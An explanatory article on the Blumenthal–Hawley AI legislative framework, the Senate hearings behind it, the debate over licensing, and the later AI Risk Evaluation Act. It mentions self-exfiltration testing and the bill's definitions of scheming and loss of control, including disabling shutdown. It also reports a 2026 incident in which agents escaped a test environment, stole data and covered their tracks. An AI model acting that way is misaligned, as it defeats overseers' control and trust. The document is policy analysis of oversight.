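# The Blumenthal–Hawley framework for a U.S. AI Act and the bills that followed it

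## The Senate hearings that led to the framework

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act is a short outline for a federal law on artificial intelligence. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published it in September 2023. Their proposal would have required companies to obtain a government licence before working on advanced or high-risk AI, created a new independent body to oversee those companies, and given injured people a right to sue. The outline never became a comprehensive bill. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (the Evaluation Act), which would make developers submit their systems to federal testing. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

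### Procedure and vocabulary

The two senators developed their ideas in the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, an eleven-member part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Blumenthal chaired it in 2023 because his party held the majority, and Hawley led the minority side as ranking member. A subcommittee can call witnesses and question them under oath, and its members can use the answers when they write legislation, but a bill becomes law only if both chambers of Congress pass it and, normally, the president signs it. A bill consists of exact legal text, with definitions, duties and penalties that legislators can amend and vote on. Legislators use an outline, which has no such text, to tell colleagues and companies what they would like a bill to do.

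Licensing means that a company needs a government body's permission before it may develop or release a product, as with new drugs and nuclear power plants in the United States. Section 230, a 1996 provision, generally protects online services from legal responsibility for content that a third party provides, according to Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023). A private right of action lets injured people sue under a law without waiting for an agency to act.

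Preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter, was a minor topic in the 2023 hearings. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, regretted that Congress had never set a preemptive national standard for online privacy. One witness worried that companies might have to train separate, expensive models if Missouri and California wrote different rules. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, had a deep affection for enforcement by state officials. State officials can also enforce federal law, so his remark left open whether the states' own AI laws would survive.

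### May 2023: an agency, a licence or a lawsuit

The first hearing took place on 16 May 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of current AI systems. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

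Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then made remarks in person that included much of what became the framework. He said companies should test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and be liable for harm. He also said some uses should be restricted or banned. He urged Congress to act quickly because he thought it had waited too long on social media, a comparison that colleagues from both parties repeated throughout the morning.

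Altman asked the senators to regulate his industry. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading to be regulated. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's computers. Independent auditors would verify the results.

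Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models would need a licence. Altman replied that the easiest measure was the amount of computing that goes into a model, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. Blumenthal and Hawley chose a computing threshold for the Evaluation Act two years later. Altman would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the case for licensing rested on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than on what existing models, including OpenAI's, could do.

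Marcus wanted supervision sooner and on a larger scale. He suggested a Cabinet-level organisation and a review before any product reaches something like 100 million people. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A developer would have to make a "safety case" showing that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would judge it. The agency would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them.

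Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM favoured what it calls precision regulation, in which the law governs particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." She conceded that licences could potentially be appropriate for some tools. She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not slow down action on present harms.

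Two Democrats challenged this position. Chris Coons of Delaware said that the existing regulators lacked both money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono objected that the same chatbot can be used for jokes or for election fraud, which makes it hard to classify under a law that sorts AI by use. Later that morning, Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether Montgomery could at least imagine the need for a nimble, specialised agency, and she said she could. By then the dispute over an agency had narrowed considerably, but the dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses had not.

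Supporters of an agency also saw risks in regulation. Altman feared that rules might slow American companies while Chinese companies moved ahead, or might impose requirements on start-ups and open-source developers that only a company like his could meet. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, and of rules that do little except keep small competitors out. Nobody on the panel represented those competitors. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

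Hawley took the capture argument furthest, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. As an alternative, he asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He said Congress could create a broad federal right of action, open to individuals and class actions, so that anyone harmed by, for example, medical or election misinformation could bring the evidence to court.

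The framework included both remedies. Its licensing regime and oversight body follow the approach of Altman, Marcus and Graham, and its private right of action follows Hawley's. Licensing is meant to stop dangerous products before release, while lawsuits compensate people afterwards. Combining them also let Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted a regulator, and Hawley, a Republican who distrusted regulators, sign the same document.

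### June 2023: the Section 230 bill

The senators acted first on lawsuits. It was unclear whether Section 230 protected the makers of chatbots. The provision covers what third parties say, and a chatbot generates its own sentences, though it does so from a user's prompt and other people's text. In May, Marcus had distinguished between reproducing content and generating it. Altman had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection and that Section 230 was probably not the right framework. When Graham asked whether an injured person could sue OpenAI under existing law, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers were also uncertain.

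On 14 June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes two provisions. One would strip AI companies of Section 230 immunity in civil claims and criminal prosecutions that involve the use or provision of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or sound). The other would let people sue in federal or state court over harm from such systems. According to Proskauer's *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023), the bill would remove most of the immunity, including the central rule that stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's words. Blumenthal called the bill a "first step" towards writing the rules of AI.

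The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023). Late that year, Hawley tried to pass it on the Senate floor by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, but failed. In his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, he argued that the bill merely made huge companies liable on the same terms as any other business.

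Opposition to the bill was unusually broad. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the industry group Chamber of Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity alongside two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The groups wrote to Senate leaders that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. No witness at the May hearing had defended Section 230 protection for AI, so the hearing had given the senators little warning of this opposition.

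### July 2023: control and supply chains

Near the end of the May hearing, Marcus and Altman remarked that the session had dealt mostly with current risks. The second hearing, on 25 July 2023, addressed longer-term risks. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila research institute in Québec; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

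Russell's written testimony, which appears in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), opens with what he calls the problem of control. He asks how humans can keep power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than humans. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended senators and witnesses in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) for a substantive discussion of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and of policies to reduce them.

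Hawley's interests were more commercial. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that he questioned the panel about large technology companies' hold on smaller AI developers, the security of the AI supply chain, and the movement of AI-related jobs abroad. Of these topics, supply-chain security is closest to the framework's later section on export controls.

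The White House had secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies the week before. Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023) reports that Blumenthal praised the administration for recognising the need to act. But he wanted binding law, and in September he presented the framework as a blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections."

### September 2023: questions for a published outline

The framework was probably published on 8 September 2023, though sources differ by a day. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) gives the 8th as the date of the announcement, and DataGuidance's *USA* adds that Blumenthal made it on Twitter. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) is dated 7 September. The likely explanation is that the senators described the framework to the *New York Times*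 in interviews on Thursday the 7th, when they were still planning to announce it (Kang, *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*, 2023).

The third hearing took place on 12 September, after the framework was published, so its witnesses could comment on the published version but could not have shaped it. The witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal told them that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism, according to the transcript printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He also said he could tie the framework's proposals to specific comments by Altman and other earlier witnesses, though he did not go through them one by one.

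Smith backed the framework almost entirely. He thought licences were essential for the most advanced models and for certain high-risk uses, and compared them to aircraft certification, since Boeing cannot sell a new plane to an airline until the Federal Aviation Administration finds it safe. In most cases, he said, the licence should cover deployment, while for training a developer might only have to tell the oversight body when a run begins and ends. He did not want one agency to do everything. He said the FDA, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI involved.

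Ossoff asked Smith the question he had put to Altman in May. Smith replied that it is relatively easy to regulate a handful of expensive models that do 10,000 things well. But a university researcher might build a cheap open-source model that does only four things well, and someone might use it to create the next pandemic virus. A licensing rule that exempts small developers could miss that model, but a rule strict enough to cover it could mean that only a few large companies can develop AI. Smith called this one of the hard questions and did not claim to have solved it.

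Dally accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors such as medicine, where an error can kill a patient. He wanted lighter rules elsewhere, such as for a building's heating system, where an error wastes some power. He doubted that any government could control the creation of models, because the parameters of even very large ones fit on a big USB drive and developers who met obstacles in America would go abroad. He also dismissed the main fear of the July hearing, uncontrollable general intelligence, as "science fiction, not reality." Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true.

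Nvidia and Microsoft disagreed about chip exports. Dally, of Nvidia, said that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI, and that foreign customers who could not buy American chips would buy others, and programmers would then write software for those. Smith, of Microsoft, answered that preventing abuse was the best reason in the world to lose business. He outlined a system in which some countries could receive chips only for use in trusted, licensed data centres whose operators know their customers. Each position suited the speaker's company, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft runs data centres.

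Hartzog, by contrast, argued for stronger regulation. He considered transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles "half measures", necessary but too weak to change the business incentives behind harmful products, and he said the same of audits and certifications. He wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, legal duties of loyalty and care towards the people those systems affect, and outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He did praise the framework for using many different tools.

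An exchange between Hawley and Smith showed how little of this yet bound the companies. Hawley wanted Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot, then 13, and asked why parents should trust the company with their children. Smith said he was not asking for trust, and that this was the purpose of a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that none existed. Smith would not commit to a higher age and said the chatbot could help, for example, an eighth-grader struggling with algebra.

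Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the subcommittee, said at the same hearing that Congress was not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose" and would more likely take small steps. One such step was his bill with Senator Brian Schatz, which would give consumers the right to know when content comes from AI and who owns the system.

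The year ended without a comprehensive bill, but the hearings continued. On 17 September 2024, in a session titled "Insiders' Perspectives", the subcommittee heard from William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google AI researcher; Helen Toner of Georgetown University; and David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

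## What the 2023 framework proposed and how it was received

The framework runs to about 500 words under five headings. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal contains no definitions, deadlines or penalties.

A company that had trained a chatbot model about as capable as GPT-4, the OpenAI model the senators gave as an example, could learn from the framework roughly what kinds of duties it would have. At several points, though, it could not work out what to do.

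### Licences and the oversight body

The framework would require companies to register with a new independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to supply information about its models and run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (rules for collecting and handling data) and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers. The senators suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. The body would also report on new technology and AI's economic effects, including effects on jobs.

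The framework's only requirement for the body's staff is that they follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry. The senators did not specify how many people the body would need, who would appoint its leaders or how Congress would fund it.

Fernhill's first difficulty is telling whether it must register. The framework gives GPT-4 as an example of a "sophisticated" model but sets no threshold for training compute or test scores. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) endorsed the licensing proposal but asked for specific criteria in the eventual bill. Like Altman, the group wanted the criteria to change as algorithms improved. It also suggested a fast exemption for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as software for forecasting demand.

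Sources also disagree about when Fernhill would need the licence. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators wanted to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a mostly Stanford team, read the same text as requiring a licence to deploy in their law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). If WIRED was right, Fernhill would need the licence before training its model.

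*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published two months before the framework, gave reasons for requiring licences to deploy AI models and to develop them. A deployment licence resembles the requirement that medicines be approved before sale. A development licence also covers the months before release, when someone could steal or leak the model and its developer may already be using it internally.

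When Fernhill applies for a licence, auditors can check that the four programmes exist, but the senators set no standard for how good the programmes must be or which test results should block a release. Guha and colleagues consider such standards especially hard to set for general-purpose models. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but a model like Fernhill's has no single use to imitate. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly commented that the government needs to define the harms developers must prevent before it can license them. It suggested the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of past failures, as a starting point.

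Anderljung and colleagues partly answered this by proposing that developers test for particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and that outside experts also examine the model. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice, proposes a much stricter test. A developer would have to show that its system is ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its potential benefits outweigh its risks. The same Fernhill model might pass the first kind of audit and fail the second.

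Suppose Fernhill gets its licence, releases the model and a month later updates it to fix errors. An update can change how a model behaves or how easily people can misuse it, so a bill would have to specify which updates need a new application. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with the FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024 and had begun to explore approving some future updates in advance, but those devices have much narrower purposes than a chatbot. Reviews could also be slow. In 2018 the FDA took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application, and in that time Fernhill might have trained a successor.

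The framework gives Fernhill no appeal if the body refuses or revokes the licence, and it sets no penalty for releasing the model anyway. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of approval schemes, Mark and Scher (2025) think that due process challenges would be a small problem, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They worry more that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. They conclude that existing agencies could not set up such a scheme on their own authority, so Congress would have to pass a law.

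### The dispute over licensing

Much of the debate about licensing began before the framework's release in September 2023, in response to Altman's proposal. That June, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licences would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They thought this would reduce safety as well as competition. If thousands of apps run on one model, they share its security flaws, and if every employer screens applicants with the same model, one person could be rejected by all of them.

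Guha and colleagues share the worry that licensing would favour large firms. They cite a study that estimated the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure includes research, so it is only a loose guide to the cost of an AI licence, but even a much smaller sum could deter a start-up.

Anderljung and colleagues, among the best-known advocates of licensing, had proposed a narrower rule than the framework's. They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, and warned that applying it to the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The senators gave GPT-4, one of those systems, as an example of a model that would need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues also accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

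The framework has no separate rule for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that other people can run and modify the model. If Fernhill published its weights, it could not recall them after losing its licence, and it might never learn of incidents it had a duty to report. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that decades of experience in information security favour openness over secrecy, and Guha and colleagues argued that licensing could make it harder for users to expose a model's faults. Quartz reported that Altman proposed a compromise that would leave companies and open-source projects free to develop models below a significant capability threshold. This would protect small projects, but not an open model as capable as Fernhill's.

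Any such threshold becomes harder to enforce over time. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. They thought a compute threshold would work for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to cross it.

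That is a strong argument against relying on licensing permanently, but a weaker one against licensing at all, because a few years could matter a great deal. The Center for AI Policy, for example, thought that catastrophic risks might arrive within three to ten years. The claim that developers can ignore licences is also in some tension with the claim that licences would shut developers out. Both could be true if honest small companies obeyed the law and malicious ones did not, which would be the worst result for safety.

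A threshold based on scale would also miss the cheap but dangerous models that Smith had described in September. Brookings, responding to Altman's proposal, called licensing especially insufficient if it applied only above a certain scale of capabilities. The framework partly closes this gap by covering high-risk uses whatever the size of the model, but facial recognition is the only such use it names. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) found that drug-style approval fits advanced AI poorly, in part because the regulated product is hard to define. Another reason was deep uncertainty about the harms, since a regulator cannot easily weigh risks when nobody can estimate their probability.

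Kapoor and Narayanan went further on regulatory capture than Marcus had in May, because they regarded the industry's lobbying for licences as capture already under way. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules would address only conduct inside the new body. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, listed other safeguards, such as a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated. They also thought that an agency without its own experts would be easier to capture, which makes the framework's lack of provisions on staffing and funding a more serious gap than it may look.

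Some conservatives objected on free-speech grounds. Americans for Prosperity asked in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* whether an unfriendly government would license a conservative chatbot. The legal position is unsettled. Mark and Scher describe a 1996 case in which a researcher challenged a licence requirement for his encryption program, and a federal court in California agreed with him that software was a form of speech. They still expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for AI models if it includes procedural safeguards for applicants. A bill based on the framework would have to add those safeguards.

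Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* opposed a single AI regulator for a more practical reason, similar to the one IBM gave in May. It argued that a new agency could duplicate or contradict the work of existing ones. The brief preferred incident reporting and outside audits under government supervision. The framework also includes incident reporting and audits, so Congress could have adopted much of the Stanford approach by keeping those duties and dropping the licensing requirement.

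### Liability for harm

Under the second heading, both the oversight body and injured individuals could sue AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court will recognise. Congress would fill gaps in existing law and clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. It would also prohibit three harms that were already appearing: sexually explicit deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference. On the day of the September hearing, Hawley joined Senator Amy Klobuchar and others in introducing a bill against deceptive AI content in elections.

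Suppose a man follows medical advice from Fernhill's model, is seriously injured and sues. Fernhill cannot rely on Section 230. But the framework gives no standard of care, which leaves unclear whether the man must prove that Fernhill was careless or only that its model caused his injury. It also leaves unclear whether Fernhill's licence counts in its defence, and how a court should divide the blame between Fernhill and a clinic if the man used the model through the clinic's app.

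The Center for AI Policy proposed an explicit duty of care for developers of advanced AI, and joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full sum from a developer when the person who misused the model cannot pay. For damage above $100 million, it proposed strict liability, under which a victim need not prove negligence. It argued that AI changes too fast for any detailed standard of care to stay current, and that a developer whose system does that much damage was probably negligent. The second claim is doubtful, since a careful company could also cause a disaster with a technology it does not fully understand. The man's injury would fall far below the $100 million threshold, so he would still have to prove negligence.

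The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in a client note, *Oversight of AI* (2023), that the private right of action could bring a "spate" of lawsuits, though it would also let people assert their rights. Microsoft's position on Section 230 was more open-ended than the senators'. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported replacing it with "new approaches that are a better fit for AI technology" but did not specify them.

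### Export controls and sanctions

The third and shortest part would have Congress use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit transfers of advanced AI models, hardware and related technology to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations. The senators did not list the other countries, define an advanced model or name an enforcing agency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was already restricting China's access to advanced AI chips.

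These rules would probably stop Fernhill from selling its model to a Chinese company. It is unclear whether they would also stop it from publishing the weights online, where the same company could download them. Guha and colleagues note that governments have concentrated on hardware because software exports are so hard to track, and that chip companies may alter their products to avoid the hardware controls. Nvidia objected at the September hearing that foreign buyers would turn to other suppliers.

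The Center for AI Policy supported the controls but thought the bureau lacked the resources to enforce them. It asked for more funding and for a registry of powerful chips, to which sellers would report each change of ownership. It also argued that American companies would find it easier to cooperate on safety if foreign rivals could not quickly copy each breakthrough.

### Transparency

Developers would have to disclose, in simple terms, "essential information" about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies that deploy the model. They would also have to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know when they are interacting with AI. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or mark them by other technical means, but not AI output in general. The oversight body would run a public database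 with information about models, including significant incidents and failures that cause harm.

Fernhill would therefore have to publish information about its training data, but it would not know how much detail to give or whether it could withhold trade secrets. It also would not know how serious an incident must be to require a report, or how soon it would have to report one.

Guha and colleagues report that experts dispute whether anyone can reliably watermark AI output, particularly text. Smith was more optimistic about images and audiovisual content. He pointed to a coalition that develops ways to record where content came from, founded by companies and organizations including Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript, he added that written text needs more thought, because a person may use AI for a first draft and then make the words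 their own.

Incident reporting was much less controversial. CSET and the Stanford researchers had reservations about licensing, but both favoured collecting incident reports so that regulators could learn which harms actually occur.

### Consumers and children

The last part mainly concerns companies that use AI to make decisions about people. In "high-risk or consequential situations", they would need "safety brakes", including notice when AI is making a decision, particularly an adverse one, and a right to human review. If a bank used Fernhill's model to reject a mortgage application, the bank would have to tell the applicant and, presumably, let her request human review. The senators did not specify how soon the review must happen or whether the reviewer must be able to reverse the decision. Consumers would also have control over how AI systems use their personal data, and generative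 AI "involving kids" would face strict limits. The framework does not specify an age, give examples of those limits, or identify who would enforce this part.

Smith, the framework's most prominent corporate supporter, praised it for recognising the need for safety brakes, but he used the term differently, to mean a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Under his proposal, regulators would decide which systems need a brake, developers would build it in, and the companies running the systems would test it regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, where the data centre operator could provide a second brake if the first failed. The framework requires none of this.

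### Support for the framework as a whole

The main addition Microsoft requested was a section on using AI to improve government services. Smith also suggested, as a modest first step, that the government require its contractors to attest that they follow standards based on the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Congress could apply this requirement first to systems that affect people's rights or access to important services, and widen it later.

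The advocacy groups that endorsed the framework had different priorities. The Center for AI Policy singled out five elements for support, all from the parts on licensing, liability and export controls. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted a licensing regime to address bias and discrimination as well as loss of human control, and rejected the idea that Congress had to choose between present and future harms. They suggested a body similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was an odd model for licensing because carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need the agency's approval before sale.

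Nearly a year after the framework appeared, Salvador (2024) observed in *Certified Safe* that nobody had yet published a comprehensive, detailed design for approval regulation of advanced AI and assessed whether it would work. Salvador set out to do both.

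## The bills that followed: federal testing, liability and child protection

Hawley and Blumenthal did not turn their licensing plan into a bill. On 29 September 2025 they introduced the Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced AI systems and use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules. Their ideas on liability, personal data and child safety went into separate bills, some of them introduced with other senators.

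### Which systems and developers the Evaluation Act covers

The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to its text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Engineers often estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the sum of the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software works out how to correct it.

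Suppose Fernhill, the imaginary developer from the example above, trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The estimate, which doesn't depend on what the model can do, is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25. That is 10% below the line. Fernhill could use up to about 33 trillion tokens and stay outside the bill. With 60 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.8 × 10^26, well over the line.

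The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law, which requires the same steps as an ordinary bill. Altman had told the senators in 2023 that a computing threshold would need to change as algorithms improved. Under this procedure, any change would have to wait for Congress to act.

The duties fall on anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, though the bill does not define "substantially". Under this wording, a start-up that substantially altered an open model above the threshold would count as a developer, even if its own training used very little computing.

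### What developers would have to do

A developer would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and give the Secretary, on request, whatever was needed to run it. This could include the system's code, training data, weights and architecture details. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting both duties. Deployment includes selling access to a model or publishing its weights.

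The bill requires participation in testing but sets no passing grade. If the tests found that Fernhill's model deceived its operators, the department would send Fernhill a report identifying the risk, and Fernhill could still lawfully release the model. Some press accounts made the bill sound like an approval system. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban on consumer release until a model meets the bill's "required safety criteria", and fines for operating without "government clearance", but the bill contains no such criteria and requires no such clearance.

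Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason (2025) reported. The Secretary would have no formal veto, but Ball's worry has some basis in the drafting. The bill does not define participation or say whether testing must finish before release. It sets no deadline for completing a test and provides no procedure for appealing a request for information. An official who wanted to delay a model could keep asking for more material, and the developer would have to comply, go to court or risk the fine.

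The ban leaves a large gap because it covers only deployment, which means giving someone access outside the developer's custody. Fernhill could still use an untested model internally, for example to write code or run experiments. The duty to take part is wider, because a company can become a covered developer by taking steps to begin a training run. The department could therefore demand the weights of an unreleased model, and Fernhill would risk the fine if it refused, but the department could not order it to stop using the model.

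Events in 2026 made that gap more important. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) said that about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. The case became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the AI model hosting company the agents hacked. A ban on deployment would not have applied to agents in a developer's own tests. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. The Evaluation Act would give the department access to models at those stages but does not specify when testing must happen.

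The fine for breaking either the participation duty or the deployment ban is at least $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the minimum fine would be about 0.7% of daily revenue. This suggests that the minimum would not hurt the largest companies, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged it high enough to do so. For a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million, the same fine would be 18 times daily revenue. The bill sets no maximum, so a large company could face a higher fine, but it gives no criteria for deciding how much higher.

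It is also unclear how to count the days of violation when a developer illegally publishes weights. Publication might count as a one-day violation with a $1 million penalty, or as a violation that never ends because nobody can recall the files.

### What the Energy Department would do

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. The bill sets no start date for developers' duties, so they would presumably apply at once, before there was a programme to join. Read literally, the bill could halt every release for up to three months. The department would more likely treat developers as compliant until it could test their systems, but adding a sentence to the bill could remove the doubt.

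The programme would offer standardised, classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an adverse AI incident. Its red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. Their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways to make a model ignore its safety rules) the department expects in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures identified, and the department would develop recommendations for containing and reducing the risks.

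The definition of an adverse AI incident covers loss of control, the risk that an adversary will weaponize a system, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming, and attempts at any of these. Scheming means that a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. Loss of control is defined broadly enough to cover any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that swears after its developer told it not to would qualify, as would one that disables its own shutdown mechanism. The department would need its own scale of severity to make the results useful.

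The definition also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which red teams cannot observe in a laboratory. A model's effect on jobs, for example, depends on how many employers adopt it and what they do with their workers, so the department would have to add economic research to its technical tests.

Within 360 days of enactment the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months of results to draw on. The Secretary would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures, outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and suggest whether oversight needed more money or a new agency. The framework would have created licences and an oversight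 body at once, but the bill requires only recommendations on them, which Congress could ignore. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year.

The department would also help Congress judge whether controlled AI systems could reach artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can, or could easily come to, pursue broad objectives autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Biometric Update said this might be the bill's most controversial clause. The department would only produce proposals, and nothing in the bill lets the government take over a company.

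The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Support and criticism

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, told FedScoop that if Silicon Valley was right about what it was building, Congress needed to get serious about oversight (*Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*). Blumenthal argued that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). When he and Hawley pressed for a vote in September 2026, they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

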